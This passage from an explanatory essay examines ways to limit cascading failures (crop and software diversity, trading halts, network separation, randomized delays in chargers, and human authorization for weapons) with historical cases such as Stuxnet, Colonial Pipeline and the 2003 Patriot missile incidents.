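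Some of the best evidence that diversity limits damage comes from farming. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2000 on a large experiment in Yunnan, China, in which farmers planted rice vulnerable to a fungus among resistant varieties. The disease was 94% less severe on the vulnerable rice than when that rice grew alone. There are similar cases in computing, though without a controlled comparison. For example, the CrowdStrike failure left Apple and Linux machines running.

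Diversity costs money because every version needs maintenance, and a neglected version may have more flaws than a single well-maintained one. Products that look different may also share a component, as many AI agents share a language model. Stein notes that some regulators already monitor how much critical organizations depend on a few models.

### Trading halts

A trading halt gives people time to find out why prices are moving. During the flash crash, the price of the E-mini steadied just after a five-second pause, which suggests that even a short halt can interrupt a chain of reactions. In March 2020, sharp falls in prices stopped trading across the American stock market for 15 minutes on each of four days. The market kept falling until later that month, but the pandemic gave people a real reason to sell, which a halt can't remove.

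Badly designed halts can make things worse. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders could not reliably compare the price of a fund with the prices of the shares it held, so some funds traded far below their value. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed the stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator then suspended it.

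Halts also work only if someone has the authority to stop everything at once. An exchange has that authority over its own market, but nobody has it over the internet.

### Separate networks

Separating networks removes the connections that let a failure spread. The power cut in Ghana that saved Maersk's data did this by accident. Companies can separate their networks deliberately by keeping the computers that run machinery apart from those that handle email and invoices, and they can store backups offline.

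Separation is often less complete than it looks. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's centrifuges, probably on a USB drive, even though their control computers weren't connected to the internet. In May 2021, criminals infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, although there was no sign that the attackers had reached its controls. Separation also makes remote maintenance harder, so staff are tempted to create unrecorded connections.

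Engineers can weaken a connection without cutting it. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers for electric cars to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before starting or stopping, so they don't all change demand at once. The same delay in heaters would help protect the grid in the example. But a worm that controlled a heater's software could remove the delay unless the manufacturer had built it into a part that the software can't change.

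### Human authorization for weapons

Requiring a person to authorize an attack limits what a simple rule can do with a weapon. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 are the best evidence for this, because each time people checked or doubted a warning that an automatic system might have acted on. In the earlier illustration, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 23% to about 1% if two officers had to agree and their errors were independent. Officers who look at the same screen don't make independent errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

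A person who routinely accepts what a machine recommends adds little protection. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three people. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust its software. Human authorization works better when the person has time, an independent source of information and permission to refuse.

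Armies give up speed when they require a person to authorize each attack, and they may be unable to attack at all when jamming cuts a drone's radio link. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. No such rule would stop a group that wanted to kill at random, so governments would have to rely on restrictions on explosives and bulk drone purchases, and on physical defences such as nets.
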